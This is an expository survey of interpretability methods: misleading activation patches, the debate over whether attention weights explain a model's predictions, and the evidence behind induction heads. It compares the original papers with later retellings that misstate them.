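Suppose a researcher suspects the network carries its input in the sum of A and B. To test this, she runs the network on 1 but replaces the sum with its value from the run on 5, keeping the difference between A and B unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays 1, so A becomes 3 and B becomes 2. The output changes from 1 to 5, as she predicted.

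This patch is perfect when judged by its effect on the output, but her hypothesis is wrong. In a normal run, the output comes entirely from C. A follows the input but has no connection to the output, and B could affect the output but is always zero. The patch uses the variation in A to change B, which creates a route that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect-object task, they used an automated search to find a direction that encodes which name came first. They searched in the running total of the components' outputs and in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributed little to the task. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

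| What they patched | MLP layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction, without the part that relevant later components ignore | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All the activations at that point | −8 | 123.6 |

Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. If the layer carried this information, that patch should have worked at least as well as patching one direction in it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. In the running total, all three patches worked, so the method can find a real mechanism. But researchers who looked only at the top row could have reported a mechanism in both places.

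Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think a genuine representation will usually lie partly in directions that later components ignore, so finding such a part is no reason for suspicion. They also note that the MLP patch flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components in GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without flipping it alone.

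The dispute is partly about whether a network has a single correct description. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for the tiny network are arbitrary, because rotating the axes used to describe its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that one network can have several valid descriptions. Makelov and colleagues reply that redescribing GPT-2 in this way would require mixing separate components. They also find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of directions that matter but normally cancel out. Even Wu and colleagues say only that a perfect score makes an explanation faithful "under the set of interventions we perform". An explainer that presents a successful patch as proof of how the model works therefore goes further than either group.

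### An audit of causal claims

Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a result shows a cause. One condition for patching is that the patch does not activate a route the model normally leaves unused, and the patch in the tiny network violates it. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether interpretability papers state their assumptions by coding ten of them on four questions. It argues that papers making causal claims should state these assumptions, as economists do, because a good validation score, such as 87 per cent faithfulness, is no substitute for stating them.

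| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | An explicit cause without a stated basis: 2. An implicit cause: 8. |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | In a dedicated section: 0. In part: 6. Not at all: 4. |
| Is there a test that could prove the claim wrong? | Yes: 0. In part: 3. No: 7. |
| Do the authors treat a validation score as causal support? | Yes: 5. In part: 3. No: 2. |

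Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, a single coder judged them, and they warn against treating the counts as rates for the field. None of the papers has a dedicated section, which is not very surprising because the custom comes from another discipline. The answers about validation scores are more informative. Only two papers clearly distinguished validation from causation, and both, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were written to show how validation can fail.

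Two other coders then judged 30 papers from little more than their titles and abstracts. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 treated a validation score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 contains a dedicated section on assumptions, which nobody could learn from an abstract. They explain in the main text that the coders did not read the full papers, but in their abstract they write only that such sections "are absent".

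The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for tests that could prove it wrong, 0.43 for validation scores and 0.26 for assumptions. When another coder labelled the same papers, agreement with the earlier labels on assumptions was only 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case because it shows how rarely authors state assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that an abstract is the wrong place to look for assumptions.

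### Checking the audit against the originals

Lin and Liu also summarise the papers they audited, and several of these summaries are wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but Wang and colleagues tested every head in the model and ended up with a circuit of 26. They also write that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but the paper studied a one-layer transformer, using a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large set). Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, gives the width of the studied layer as 512 neurons, compared with 3,072 for the equivalent layers in GPT-2 Small. The mistake changes the scope of the finding by attributing a result from a very small model to a much larger one.

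Lin and Liu make another mistake that affects the audit's argument when they say that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with the problem of parallel pathways, which has a whole subsection in the paper. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that normally don't do this job took over. They named these backup name mover heads, and designed the completeness test to detect this kind of redundancy. Lin and Liu could fairly have said that the paper does not list the absence of parallel pathways as an assumption.

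The audit's account of Makelov and colleagues is stranger. It says they assumed the patched direction was the sole driver of the effect, which is almost the opposite of what their paper argues. Elsewhere, the audit correctly describes that paper as a critique of such inferences. These errors don't refute the audit's point that a validation score can't establish a cause. But a course author who used the audit as a guide to the literature would pick up several false claims, and might trust them without checking because the audit is about rigour.

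Chatbots make similar mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 credited the indirect-object circuit to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. GPT-5 also wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name's score in the output. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads instead change where the name mover heads attend. Both accounts end with the model answering "Mary", so a student who checks only that result won't notice the difference.

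## Attention as explanation: how two paper titles replaced two arguments

In the 2010s, researchers often illustrated a language model's prediction with a heatmap, which shades each word of the input text according to its attention weight. If a model rated a film review as negative and the darkest word was "waste", the heatmap suggested that "waste" was the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues as a summary of this view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They cite six more papers from 2015 to 2018 that make similar claims, and admit that one of the two researchers had done the same. The practice continued after their criticism. A year later, Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020) released *AttViz*, an online tool for viewing attention weights, so that users could inspect what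 a model had "emphasized".

A faithful explanation shows what the model's output depended on, whereas a plausible one only has to make sense to a person. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention heatmaps are faithful. Many people know the dispute that followed mainly by two titles, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, which sound like opposite answers. The papers agree on quite a lot, and their claims are narrower than the titles suggest and mostly concern a type of network that transformers have since replaced.

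### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace mainly studied a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, in both directions, and updates an internal state as it goes. The state it stores for each word can therefore contain information from the whole text. Unlike a transformer, each of their models has only one attention layer, which gives each word's state a weight. The model bases its answer on the weighted average of these states. Jain and Wallace also tried the scoring formula that transformers use, but only inside their own models, and got similar results.

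They used ten datasets. In seven, the model had to choose between two labels for a single text, such as whether a film review was positive or whether a hospital patient had diabetes. In two, it had to answer questions about a passage, and in the last, it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by all three measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. At 0.4, two rankings put 70 per cent of pairs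 in the same order.

The table shows the average correlation between attention and the other measures on some of the tasks. The averaging model is a simpler network that processes each word separately, so no word's state contains information about its neighbours.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
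| Baseball or hockey posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries (no diabetes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the recurrent model, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed better with each other on nearly every dataset, so noise in the rankings can't easily explain the result. Jain and Wallace suspect the cause is that the recurrent layer mixes information from different words before the attention layer assigns weights.

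"Attention is not Explanation" then tested whether different attention weights would have changed a trained model's answer. The first test shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and kept everything else fixed. In one review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the median change in the model's output was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. It often found weights close to the maximum possible difference. In the same review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", yet the model gave the same strongly negative rating. The main exception was patients whom the model judged to have diabetes, for whom changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words in the record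 settle the question.

Jain and Wallace make stronger claims in the abstract than in the rest of the paper, so someone who reads only the title and abstract misses their qualifications. In the abstract, they describe attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients, but in a note under the results table they say that a correlation does tend to exist, "just weakly". They also conclude in the abstract that "standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations". In the introduction they add "at least for RNN-based models" (recurrent neural networks), and in the conclusion they call attention's ability to explain predictions "at best, questionable".

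### Two heatmaps, one output

A model can shift its attention from "waste" to "was" without changing its prediction. A toy model that classifies the review "what a waste" shows how this can happen. The model gives each word's state a score and averages the scores, weighted by attention. The further the average falls below zero, the more strongly the model predicts that the review is negative.

| Word | Original attention | Altered attention | Score if the model reads each word alone | Score after recurrent reading |
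|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −3 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −4 |
| waste | 0.8 | 0.1 | −4 | −4 |

If the model reads each word alone, altering the attention changes the average from −3.2 to −0.4. Under the standard formula for converting scores to probabilities, this raises the chance that the review is positive from 4 to 40 per cent. If a recurrent network reads the review first, the average is −3.9 and the probability 2 per cent with either set of weights. The network has already carried negative information from "waste" into the state for "a", so moving attention between the two words hardly affects the result.

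The output still depends on the word "waste", since "a" would not score −4 without it. The original heatmap therefore highlights the right word, but nobody could tell that from the weights. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that attention weights don't mean much when the states are very similar.

Different weights can also give the same output when the states are not similar. If three words score −6, −4 and −2, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average of −4, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The film reviews Jain and Wallace used average 179 words, so far more combinations of weights can give the same output.

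### Serrano and Smith's test

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently studied the same question but used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights show which states matter to the layers after attention, not whether they show which of the original words matter. Using models that sorted texts into five or ten categories, they set some attention weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed.

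Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. They then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take fewer removals with a better ranking. In every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the toy case.

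Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. This summary is more useful than either of the famous titles, but less memorable. They also warn that the kinds of attention used in transformers "could have different interpretability properties".

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published part of the argument in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) as a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper addresses the revised version. They find the correlation test convincing but object to the search for alternative weights.

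Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention is explanation depends on what counts as an explanation. If the model can produce the same output with a very different attention heatmap, Jain and Wallace count that as evidence against the original heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They accept that requiring an explanation to be unique makes sense for someone who wants a single faithful account of how the model uses its inputs.

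They also object that Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, after the model had learned to use the ones it computed. In the toy case, a weight of 0.8 on "a" would give the same output, but this doesn't show that any trained model would assign that weight. Finally, Jain and Wallace had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so nobody can tell how unusual the alternative weights are.

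Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests, all on recurrent models that assign one of two labels to a text. In the first, they trained the model with equal weights on every word instead of learned attention. On the diabetes data, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one set of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets from the other tests. One of these was the collection of baseball and hockey posts, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations.

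Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights vary between training runs, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The weights barely changed between runs on sentences from film reviews, but they changed a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

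Next, they tested whether the attention weights contain useful information about words. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately, and supplied the weight for each one. If attention weights were arbitrary, using those from the recurrent model should not help. They also used weights from an adversary, a second recurrent model they had trained to copy the original's outputs with attention as different as possible. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores.

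| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were more useful than equal weights on all four datasets, and more useful than the adversary's on three, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But that doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words. A list of emotional words from a dictionary would probably help the simple model too, without explaining anything about how the original model works.

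The fourth test was the adversary itself, and its results partly support Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models that were about as accurate as the originals but attended to very different words. The average difference in attention was between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. They write that this does "lend support to the claim that attention scores are easily manipulable". But the more they pushed the attention away from the original, the more the outputs tended to change, so they call the effect in the earlier paper "a considerable exaggeration".

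The two sides agree that attention correlates only modestly with other measures of importance in these models, and that very different attention can produce nearly the same output. They disagree about whether a good explanation has to be the only one, and whether editing a trained model's attention weights is a fair test. Jain and Wallace did not claim that attention is useless, or that gradients reveal the true importance of a word. Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that the earlier paper had not ruled out attention as an explanation. This is what "not not" in their title means, and it is a much weaker claim than that attention is an explanation. They say their results should give pause to anyone hoping for "one true, faithful interpretation".

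### Does the answer depend on the task?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the earlier results came mostly from tasks where attention does very little. When a model classifies a single text, a word's weight depends only on that word's own state. The weight scales the word's contribution up or down, and the rest of the network can learn to work without this scaling. When a model compares two texts, the weights for one also depend on the other's content.

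Vashishth and colleagues trained models with equal attention weights on both kinds of task. Accuracy fell from 90.7 to 89.9 per cent on film reviews. On one set of sentence pairs, it fell from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent, about the result of guessing among the three possible answers. Translation quality fell by about a third on one dataset.

These large differences show that a model needs attention, but not that a heatmap explains its answers. Jain and Wallace had also tested sentence pairs and question answering, and on those tasks attention correlated no better with gradients than it did on film reviews. Their shuffling results may not hold beyond single texts, but the claim that attention is a faithful explanation for sentence pairs would need more evidence than this.

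By 2022 there were enough papers on the question for Bibal, Cardon and colleagues to write an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). They found that researchers in different areas often didn't cite each other, and that most had tested one or two tasks of their own choice on different kinds of model. Results that seemed to conflict were often about different things. For example, some researchers found attention heads in transformers that track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Bibal and colleagues call this a global explanation because it describes how a model works in general. It doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer, which was the original question.

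They also describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues that shows why a plausible heatmap is not enough. The researchers trained models on gender-biased data, where the right answer depended heavily on words such as pronouns, and penalised the models for attending to those words. The models still used the words, but the heatmaps no longer showed it, and users believed the models were unbiased.

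### Judging one explanation by another

Jain and Wallace's correlation test, the part of their critique that Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted, later proved problematic too. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes how the critique prompted researchers to redesign attention, for instance by making the weights sparser. Several of them then used higher agreement with gradient-based measures as evidence that their redesign was more faithful, but such agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if those measures are reliable.

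Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked this by comparing attention with five newer attribution methods, which score each word's importance, in a bidirectional LSTM and in DistilBERT, a small transformer. Attention agreed poorly with all five methods in both models, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.32. But in DistilBERT, the five methods also mostly disagreed with each other. Even two versions of the same method, SHAP, had a correlation of only 0.04 on single sentences from film reviews.

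A low correlation can also exaggerate how much explanations disagree. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", Neely and colleagues found that the heatmaps from attention and the five methods highlighted roughly the same words, even though the average correlation between them was only 0.01. The correlation measure, Kendall's tau, counts every pair of words equally, so the order of "the" and "an" matters as much as the order of the words a reader would look at.

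They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. Their evidence is strong for transformers, but their results for the LSTM on full film reviews look much like Jain and Wallace's. There, the five other methods agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.94, while attention's correlations with them were between 0.20 and 0.25. Part of the agreement among the five is automatic, because some of them compute their scores in largely the same way. Still, the original test looks more reasonable on the models it was designed for than on those it was later applied to.

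Neely and colleagues suggest instead trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition. That would catch an absurd heatmap but not the ones in Pruthi's experiment, which looked fine to users. Bibal and colleagues say it is still an open question how to measure faithfulness.

### How others retell the dispute

Retellings of these papers differ most in whether they mention the recurrent network. In their survey, *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), Galassi, Lippi and Torroni describe attention as a tool for interpreting networks "even if it cannot be considered a reliable means of explanation". They cite two papers there without naming the models or tasks tested. Bibal and colleagues note that the three also point out that Jain and Wallace considered only faithful explanations.

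*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarizes Jain and Wallace's finding as "attention weights do not tend to correlate with important features". This leaves out the recurrent network and misstates what they measured. They compared attention with other *estimates* of importance, which they warned readers not to treat as the truth. Just before this summary, the survey calls attention weights "a direct indication" of what is most important to a model, which is the claim in dispute. But it accurately reports that the reply showed only that the case against attention was unproven, and it advises researchers to be careful.

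Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, write that Wiegreffe and Pinter, along with Vashishth and colleagues, "demonstrate" that attention can sometimes provide robust explanations. This goes further than the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had said only that earlier work did not disprove attention's usefulness.

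Even specialists simplify the original argument. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jain and Wallace concluded that attention "cannot be used as a means of explanation", which is much firmer than the paper's "at best, questionable". Their summary names the three kinds of task but not the type of model. Their table of tasks and models covers later studies but leaves out the two papers that started the debate.

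Neither 2019 paper tested a transformer, but readers who aren't told the type of model can easily assume that the dispute was about transformers. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that transformers and BERT, an early transformer language model, led researchers to visualise attention, and that criticism arose "in response". They then cite both 2019 papers, although the practice that Jain and Wallace criticised went back to at least 2015. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mixes transformers with earlier models more directly. It describes work showing that attention in transformers follows grammar, then states that this "contradicts" Jain and Wallace. Both findings can be true, because evidence that attention follows grammar in a transformer doesn't show whether attention explains how an LSTM classifies a film review.

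Longer explainers tend to keep more detail. Jacobsen's University of Cambridge student slides on *Attention is not Explanation* reduce the results to "Weak correlation" and "Negligible Changes". But he identifies the model as a Bi-LSTM, lists the "strong focus on binary classification and LSTMs" as a weakness, and notes that some of the paper's own results favour attention. He also mistakenly writes "basketball" for baseball, but this doesn't affect the finding.

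In a companion set of slides, *Attention is not not explanation*, Nagappan correctly writes that the reply attacks the earlier method "instead of proving that attention is explanatory", and that weights can be meaningful without being a good explanation. Elsewhere, he overstates the disagreement. One slide presents the experiment with borrowed weights as a "counter" to the correlation test, although Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that test convincing. Presenting a debate as claim and counterclaim makes it easy to follow but leaves little room for points of agreement.

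Dai's 2021 blog post, *The Attention Interpretability Debate*, has the opposite problem. It describes the experiments in unusual detail but gets one result wrong. Dai mentions the bidirectional LSTM, describes the correlations as modest and explains the experiments one by one. The error concerns the curves that show how much the outputs change as the adversary's attention moves away from the original. Dai writes that they show attention is "NOT easily manipulable", but the paper says the reverse. He noticed the conflict and decided that the paper contradicted itself, although its two passages on the curves agree.

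Some short retellings describe the findings accurately. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019), state that the alternative weights exist "with a Bi-RNN or CNN encoder" (a CNN is a convolutional network, which Jain and Wallace also tried) on tasks such as classifying text. They treat transformers as a separate question that needs its own experiments. A thesis, *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), locates the problems in "a simple RNN-based model" and says that there is "not necessarily a strong correlation" between attention and gradients. Stating the scope takes only a few extra words, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it.

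### Attention patterns in current research

Interpretability researchers still often look at attention patterns, but mostly to decide what to test next. Attention patterns helped them find induction heads, for example. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues backed up the attention patterns with ablations. Barez and colleagues also treat finding a circuit and verifying its causal role as separate steps. Interventions aren't always conclusive either, since Makelov and colleagues found that some patches are misleading.

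*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models sometimes use a word after being told not to, shows how little attention patterns can reveal on their own. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. A heatmap of these averages would look almost the same whether the model obeyed or not. The averages therefore don't support the natural guess that a model fails because it attends to the forbidden word and overlooks the "Do not", though they cover all heads and could hide a single head that behaves differently. The paper also cautions that attention weights are a "routing signal" and do not directly indicate what information the model uses.

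## Induction heads: from a hedged hypothesis to a settled mechanism

In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences in very small transformers. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They hedged the proposal and graded their evidence for it, but several explainers have since presented it as an established fact. Later experiments count against one common reading of the proposal, in which in-context learning means learning a task from examples.

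### The two-head circuit

Suppose a model reads "Tim Berg met Ann and Tim", where each word is one token. A good guess for the next word is "Berg", even if the model never saw that name in training. Elhage and colleagues described a circuit that produces this guess with two heads. One of them, the previous-token head, is in an earlier layer than the other and copies each token's identity one position to the right.

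| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Tim | Berg | met | Ann | and | Tim |
| Copied from the position before | | Tim | Berg | met | Ann | and |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6, it compares the current token, "Tim", with the bottom row. The match is at position 2, so the head attends there, copies the token "Berg" and raises its logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). Researchers write the rule as A B … A → B. It works for any two tokens, so the head doesn't need a stored list of common phrases.

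The circuit needs two layers because heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't use each other's output. In a standard one-layer model, a head at position 6 could compare "Tim" only with the tokens themselves, and nothing at position 2 would show that "Berg" had followed "Tim".

Elhage and colleagues could read this mechanism from the learned parameters of two-layer models without MLPs, but even there the description is a simplification. In a comment that accompanies the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reports that Redwood Research replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. The previous-token head kept 99 per cent. The induction head kept about 65 per cent when it attended only to exact matches and the first token, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 per cent.

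Other models may reach the same output differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds the previous "Tim" and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends one place to the right of that position.

### The behavioural definition

MLP layers make it much harder to trace a circuit through a model's parameters. For their work on larger models, Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the earlier copy is the only useful clue to what comes next. The head must show both prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and copying, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to.

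In the sequence "fig ton sky pea fig ton sky pea", an induction head should attend from the second "fig" to the first "ton", from the second "ton" to the first "sky", and from the second "sky" to the first "pea". If the head gives these targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, its prefix-matching score is the average, 0.8. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, repeated four times, and averaged the score over ten such sequences. Their copying score compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the logits of the other tokens in the sequence. It runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended one.

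These scores measure only what a head does, so a high score doesn't show that the head relies on a previous-token head. Heads that Olsson and colleagues count as induction heads can also do quite different things with ordinary text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one such head copies passages of Harry Potter word for word and scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another, which seems to help translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying.

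Prefix matching is easy to describe backwards, and the paper's own definition does so. In it, the head attends to tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". But at the second "Tim", the head attends to "Berg", which was preceded by the first "Tim". The next sentence of the definition gives the right direction. According to the paper's change log, the text originally had "preceded by", which the authors considered a mistake and replaced in September 2022.

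### The evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with between one and 40 layers, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was less than 0.15 nats early in training (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). It grew to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. These models then gave a typical token at position 500 about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability as one at position 50, up from less than 1.2 times before the change.

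Induction heads formed in the same window, and the models' predictions changed as expected if they had started copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Oddly, the score ended up about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. Large models are far better than tiny ones at few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, so the similar scores are a reason not to read the score as a measure of that ability. Olsson and colleagues claim only that loss correlates with performance on such tasks on average.

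The two changes may also have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms. To test the connection more directly, they changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a *key* stored at each earlier position. In their "smeared key" models, each head learns how much of a key to take from the token at that position and how much from the token before it. The key at "Berg" can then include information about "Tim" without a previous-token head.

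If induction heads cause the rise in the score, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it too. Olsson and colleagues built smeared-key models with only one or two layers. The one-layer model did show the rise, and the two-layer models showed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, but warn that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

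Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from ablations. When they removed heads one at a time from small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disturb an MLP layer that uses its output. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models. They estimated that a complete set would take about ten thousand times as much computation for a model with a thousand times as many parameters. For the full-scale models, they relied mainly on the timing of the changes during training, which they tracked with 14 or 15 snapshots per model, compared with 200 for small models. They also gave a few examples of induction heads that translate or match abstract patterns.

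They graded the evidence for two claims separately:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper's main hypothesis is in the bottom right cell, where the evidence is weakest. In the abstract, Olsson and colleagues call this evidence "preliminary and indirect" and write that induction heads "might" be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. In the introduction, they call the idea "a tantalizing hypothesis". Some headings are bolder. The main part of the paper is titled "Arguments that induction heads are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", so someone who skims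 the headings will miss the hedge.

### How the claim changed as people retold it

Later in 2022, one of the paper's co-authors published a post about grokking that used induction heads as a familiar example of a phase change and described them as "the main mechanism behind how Large Language Models do in-context learning". This description drops the paper's "might". Its scope is also broader than the evidence, which strongly supported a majority only in small models. The post does keep the paper's definition of in-context learning as using distant tokens to predict the next one. The co-author obviously knew the evidence well, but the remark was background to a different experiment, and few people list caveats in that context.

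*Induction heads*, an illustrated guide that was online by January 2023, stays closer to the paper. It keeps the hedge on in-context learning, saying there is "some evidence" that induction heads "might" be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. It also says that the circuit in its diagrams performs in-context learning of "a very specific form", which is continuing a repeated sequence. Its opening sentence is bolder and calls induction heads "a well-studied and understood circuit in transformers". This is fair for the small models in which researchers had traced the circuit, but the sentence covers transformers in general. In larger models, researchers had found heads with the right behaviour without working out the mechanism.

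In March 2023, a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood Research described this problem in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. Texts often introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit and then add that they may account for most in-context learning. The circuit description comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on tiny models. The claim about in-context learning comes from the 2022 paper and uses the behavioural definition. Both statements can be accurate, but a reader who thinks they describe the same thing will conclude that researchers know, step by step, how large models learn in context. The author had talked to many people who believed something like this.

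The post also warns against inferring too much from the two scores. Random tokens remove everything else a head might respond to, so a head that does something complicated in ordinary text may copy simply because nothing else is useful. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, for example, name mover heads and induction heads have different jobs, yet two heads of each kind are in the top 10 per cent on both scores. The scores can also miss heads that matter. In a reply to a comment, the author mentions heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant text but score low as induction heads.

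Demidov and Goswami (2024) change the definition of in-context learning partway through *Induction*, a chapter of an online course from the Bau Lab. They first treat it as few-shot learning, then present the loss-based evidence as an answer to how few-shot learning works. They conclude that induction heads "contribute significantly" to in-context learning, a weaker and better-supported claim than the paper's hypothesis. But they describe the ablations without mentioning that these covered only small models.

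Demidov partly corrects this in a closing comment. He notes that the paper grades its arguments by type of model, and worries that the loss-based score reveals little about concrete tasks. Readers who get that far will have a more accurate picture than the chapter's opening gives.

Demidov and Goswami's account of the mechanism is less reliable. They write that the previous-token head looks back for earlier occurrences of a token, which is the induction head's job in the standard circuit. Their description is closer to the alternative that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, but it leaves out the step to the next position. Demidov and Goswami also write that an induction head attends to tokens "that were followed by the current one". That is backwards, but the paper has the same error.

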